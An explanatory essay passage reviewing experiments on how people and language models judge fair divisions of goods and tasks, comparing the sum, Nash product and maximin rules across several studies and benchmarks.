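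A second set of scenarios is more informative because it drew the outcomes at random from 1 to 101. Moore and colleagues report that people again preferred the proposal with the highest product to the one with the highest sum, and strongly preferred it to the one with the highest minimum, which maximin selects. Apart from ties, only this second set can provide evidence against maximin, because in the first set a proposal with a higher minimum always has a higher product too.

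They also tested a sum with a penalty for inequality. If α is the strength of the penalty, a proposal scores

(1 − α) × (average benefit) − α × (average gap between two groups)

At α = 0.3, the equal split in the example scores 35.7 and the alternative scores 27.4. People preferred the product's choice wherever it differed from this rule's, but at α = 0.2 and α = 0.3 the two never differed in the scenarios tested. At some other settings, the product was compared with a weak version of the rule. At α = 1, for example, the rule counts only inequality, so it ranks (51, 51, 51) above (51, 51, 101), although the second is better for one group and worse for nobody. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the plain sum doesn't describe what people call a compromise, but it can't distinguish the product from a moderate dislike of inequality.

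The wording of the question may have favored the product. A person who is asked for the best compromise will probably look for a proposal that gives everyone something, and might answer differently if asked which proposal does the most good. The numbers were also in dollars and days, not utilities, so a utilitarian who thinks the first 50 dollars help a group more than the next 50 could also choose the equal split.

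No group ever received less than 1, so the scenarios didn't test the product's most distinctive feature, which is that any proposal leaving a group with nothing scores zero. The ranking also depends on where zero is set. If the calculation also counted 30 dollars that each group had already saved, the unequal proposal would have the larger product.

The participants were experienced online workers rather than a cross-section of the public, and only 646 of 3,239 candidates passed a preliminary test on reading charts. They also had no stake in the outcomes they judged. Malter and Metcalfe, in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, asked people directly about the morality of two outcomes that are rational under bargaining theory. More than 80% judged one immoral, and a plurality judged the other immoral too. Their argument covers both Nash's bargaining solution and Nash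 equilibria, so it's only partly about the Nash product. But it suggests that even the best of three proposals may still strike people as wrong.

Even knowing what people find fair, an agent's designer still has to decide what the agent should do. If users must accept an arrangement before it can work, their sense of fairness is directly relevant. That sense of fairness is weaker evidence about whose interests deserve more weight, and a majority of outside judges can't consent on behalf of the group that loses.

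### How often the rules disagree

Moore and colleagues also applied the sum and the product to three existing datasets. In Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car should save, the two rules gave different results in 89 of 12,600 comparisons, or 0.7%. In NLPositionality, which contains different demographic groups' ratings of everyday behaviour, they gave different results in 3 of 291 cases, or 1%.

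The highest figure comes from Value Kaleidoscope, a collection of moral dilemmas with the values that bear on each. The paper reports 15%, but its counts (1,521 of 98,694) come to 1.5%. In one of the disagreements, Owen wants to help his friend Jake by sending flowers to Jake's girlfriend in Jake's name. The product rule favors the plan and the sum rule disfavors it. The rules here combine the "utilities" of values such as honesty and friendship, not of people.

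These are all rough estimates, and they depend on the choice of scale. In the examples from Value Kaleidoscope, every utility lies between 1 and 2. Over a range that narrow and that far from zero, the product behaves much like the sum. With random utilities from 1 to 101, the rules gave different results in 17% of scenarios. The low rates of disagreement in the datasets therefore don't show that the choice of rule would rarely matter for a shared assistant.

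### Models asked for the fairest division

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) tested four models from 2024 on ten problems that the economists Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe had put to people in 2007. Each problem asks for the fairest way to divide a few goods, and sometimes money, among people who value them differently. Each model answered each problem 100 times. The table shows how often answers had each property, and one answer can have several.

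| Who divided | Smallest gap in utility | Highest minimum | Highest sum | Pareto optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30.7% | 34.4% | 12.4% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 33.3% | 24.3% | 68.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.7% | 24.1% | 17.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.9% | 14.4% | 16.8% | 39.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.5% | 13.6% | 36.2% | 71.0% |

Hosseini and Khanna did not score the product, but anyone can calculate it for the problems they describe. In one, three people divide three goods and 5 units of money:

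| Person | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Second | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Third | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If the first person gets good 1, the second gets good 2 and the money, and the third gets good 3, everyone has 45. This division has the largest product and the highest minimum. The sum is largest when the third person gets both good 1 and good 3, which leaves the first with nothing except perhaps the money. People proposed the equal division in 55.1% of their answers. GPT-4o proposed it in 8% and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2%, and the other two models never did.

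People don't consistently maximize the product of utilities either. In another problem, one person values three goods at 49, 46 and 5, and the other at 47, 48 and 5. Maximizing the product gives the first person good 1 and the second person the other two, for utilities of (49, 53). But many people, and all four models, discarded the third good, which avoids envy and leaves the pair at (49, 48). In nine of the ten problems, the division with the smallest gap in utility wasn't Pareto optimal. An agent that copied people's sense of fairness would sometimes waste things that a user wanted.

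### What instructions changed

The models' answers depended heavily on the wording of the request. When Hosseini and Khanna asked for an allocation that was "acceptable by all" or "most desirable", or simply for "an allocation", all four models tended to maximise the sum of utilities. They followed explicit requests for the highest sum much better than requests for equality. In the problem with three goods and money, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the highest sum in 98% of its answers when asked to. It reached the highest minimum in 77% when asked for that, but equal utilities in only 2% when asked for those, although the division that gives everyone a utility of 45 satisfies both requests.

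The models probably struggle partly with the calculation. Their explanations show that they often handed out goods one at a time, giving each to whoever valued it most. That maximises the sum of utilities when values add up, but equalising utilities requires comparing different ways of dividing all the goods.

The models found equal outcomes more often when they could pick from a menu. GPT-4o then chose the division with equal utilities more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it more than 70% of the time in four of them. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B still almost never chose it.

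This preference for equality could lead a model to choose an equal outcome even when others were better for everyone. When the options for two people were (45, 40), (35, 35), (45, 65), (80, 40) and (65, 25), GPT-4o usually chose (35, 35), although three of the alternatives were better for both people. Maximizing either the product or the sum selects (80, 40), and maximin selects (45, 65).

More recently, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, report that several leading models, when told to be fair, tended to raise collective welfare instead of spreading benefits equally. They found that models followed a particular criterion best when the prompt stated it as a mathematical objective and left out the word "fairness", which otherwise led models to apply their own ideas of what is fair. A designer who wants the Nash rule should therefore ask for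 the outcome with the largest product of the listed utilities, and specify the zero point from which those utilities are measured.

### A mayor with twelve workers

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, October 2025) is a benchmark in which an agent makes a long series of assignments instead of a single division. Each of 20 language models played the mayor of a small town and assigned question-answering and mathematics tasks to 12 workers, which were smaller language models of varying ability. A worker earned a commission for each task it received, even if its answer was wrong, and the mayor could reassign a failed task.

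The benchmark measures efficiency as correct answers per unit of computing cost. It measures equality as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, applied to the number of tasks each worker received. A model's score multiplies the two:

score = (1 − Gini) × efficiency

The table compares the best and worst models with three simple rules. The scores differ slightly from the product of the two averages shown, presumably because Shi and colleagues calculated the scores separately for each of 63 task sequences.

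| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the least-served worker | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Favour the most efficient workers | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, best model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Choose at random | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High, worst model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Serving the least-served worker, with ties going to the more efficient one, beat every model, as did the rule that favoured efficient workers. Random choice beat 15 of the 20 models. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian leaning. All the models did distribute tasks less equally than random choice, but none reached 60% of the efficiency rule's result. Many were poor at the job. GPT-5-High's assignments, for example, closely followed the workers' initial test scores, and weaker models generally relied more on those scores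 than the best ones did.

Although this score is a product, it isn't Nash social welfare. If three workers shared all the tasks equally and the other nine got none, the equality score would be 0.25, the same as under the efficiency rule. That mayor could still score well if the three were efficient enough, but Nash social welfare, the product of the workers' commissions, would be zero.

"Utilitarian" is also a doubtful label for what the models did, because efficiency here benefits whoever needs the answers, not the workers. If each worker's utility is the commission earned, moving a task from one worker to another leaves the sum of utilities unchanged, except that failures create extra paid attempts. The product of utilities is largest when everyone gets the same number of tasks, which the least-served rule almost achieves.

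Instructions could shift the models towards equality, but efficiency fell. In tests on ten of the models, promising a reward for equal distributions or threatening a penalty for unequal ones raised the equality score by 0.08 on average. Efficiency fell by about 7 points under promises and 6 under threats. Limiting DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning before each decision lowered its equality score from 0.59 to below 0.5.

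### Why GPT-4 seemed to prefer the product

Moore and colleagues also gave their scenarios to language models. In 2024, with no description of either rule, GPT-4 chose the proposal with the highest product of utilities in 63 of the 72 cases where the rules disagreed, and never chose the one with the highest sum. These scenarios had little in common with the 2025 mayor tasks, where efficiency-minded models appeared to do the opposite.

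GPT-4 chose from a menu, and in all of those disagreements the proposal with the highest product was the equal split. GPT-4o's menu choices suggest that a model may pick equal outcomes because they are equal, whatever their product. GPT-4's other answers fit this explanation. Where the sum and the product favoured the same proposal, GPT-4 chose it in only 16 of 40 cases, about the rate expected from guessing, although it could calculate both when asked. The explanation is incomplete, since GPT-4 also favoured the product in the random scenarios, where exactly equal splits are rare. A general tendency to choose smaller gaps might account for that.

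The mayors had to produce equality over about a hundred assignments rather than pick an equal split, and they saw only the three most recent turns of their history. Their instructions were to work "fairly and efficiently", and the software reported both efficiency and inequality after each assignment. A model with a mild preference for equality could choose the even split in the first experiment and still give most tasks to the strongest workers in the second. Neither result shows that a model has a stable welfare function.

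### Newer models as recipients

In the most recent comparison with people, *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, September 2026), models took the role of a recipient. The study used answers from 150 people who had imagined being one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure. Models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, answered the same questions, some of which asked whether the pirate's share was acceptable, while others offered a swap with another pirate.

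The models accepted their shares less often than people did. In the comparison of the two kinds of question, people found their share acceptable 73% of the time, compared with 30% for GPT-5.6-Terra. Both people and models preferred envy-free divisions. People also accepted weaker guarantees about half the time, but the models with the most advanced reasoning almost never did.

When a swap would help one pirate without hurting the other, every model made it more than 80% of the time, while people made it less than half the time. A substantial share of people made swaps that helped someone else at their own expense, but most models never did. The three models whose reasoning the researchers analysed mostly checked for a proportional share or for envy when asked whether a share was acceptable, but mostly considered their own gain when asked about a swap.

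These results matter for agents that negotiate on behalf of separate users. The weaker guarantees that the advanced models rejected include envy-freeness up to one good, which the Nash rule meets for indivisible goods. An agent acting for Ana might therefore reject a division that Ana would have accepted. The results don't show how the newest models would divide things among other people, and Han and colleagues didn't test the Nash product.
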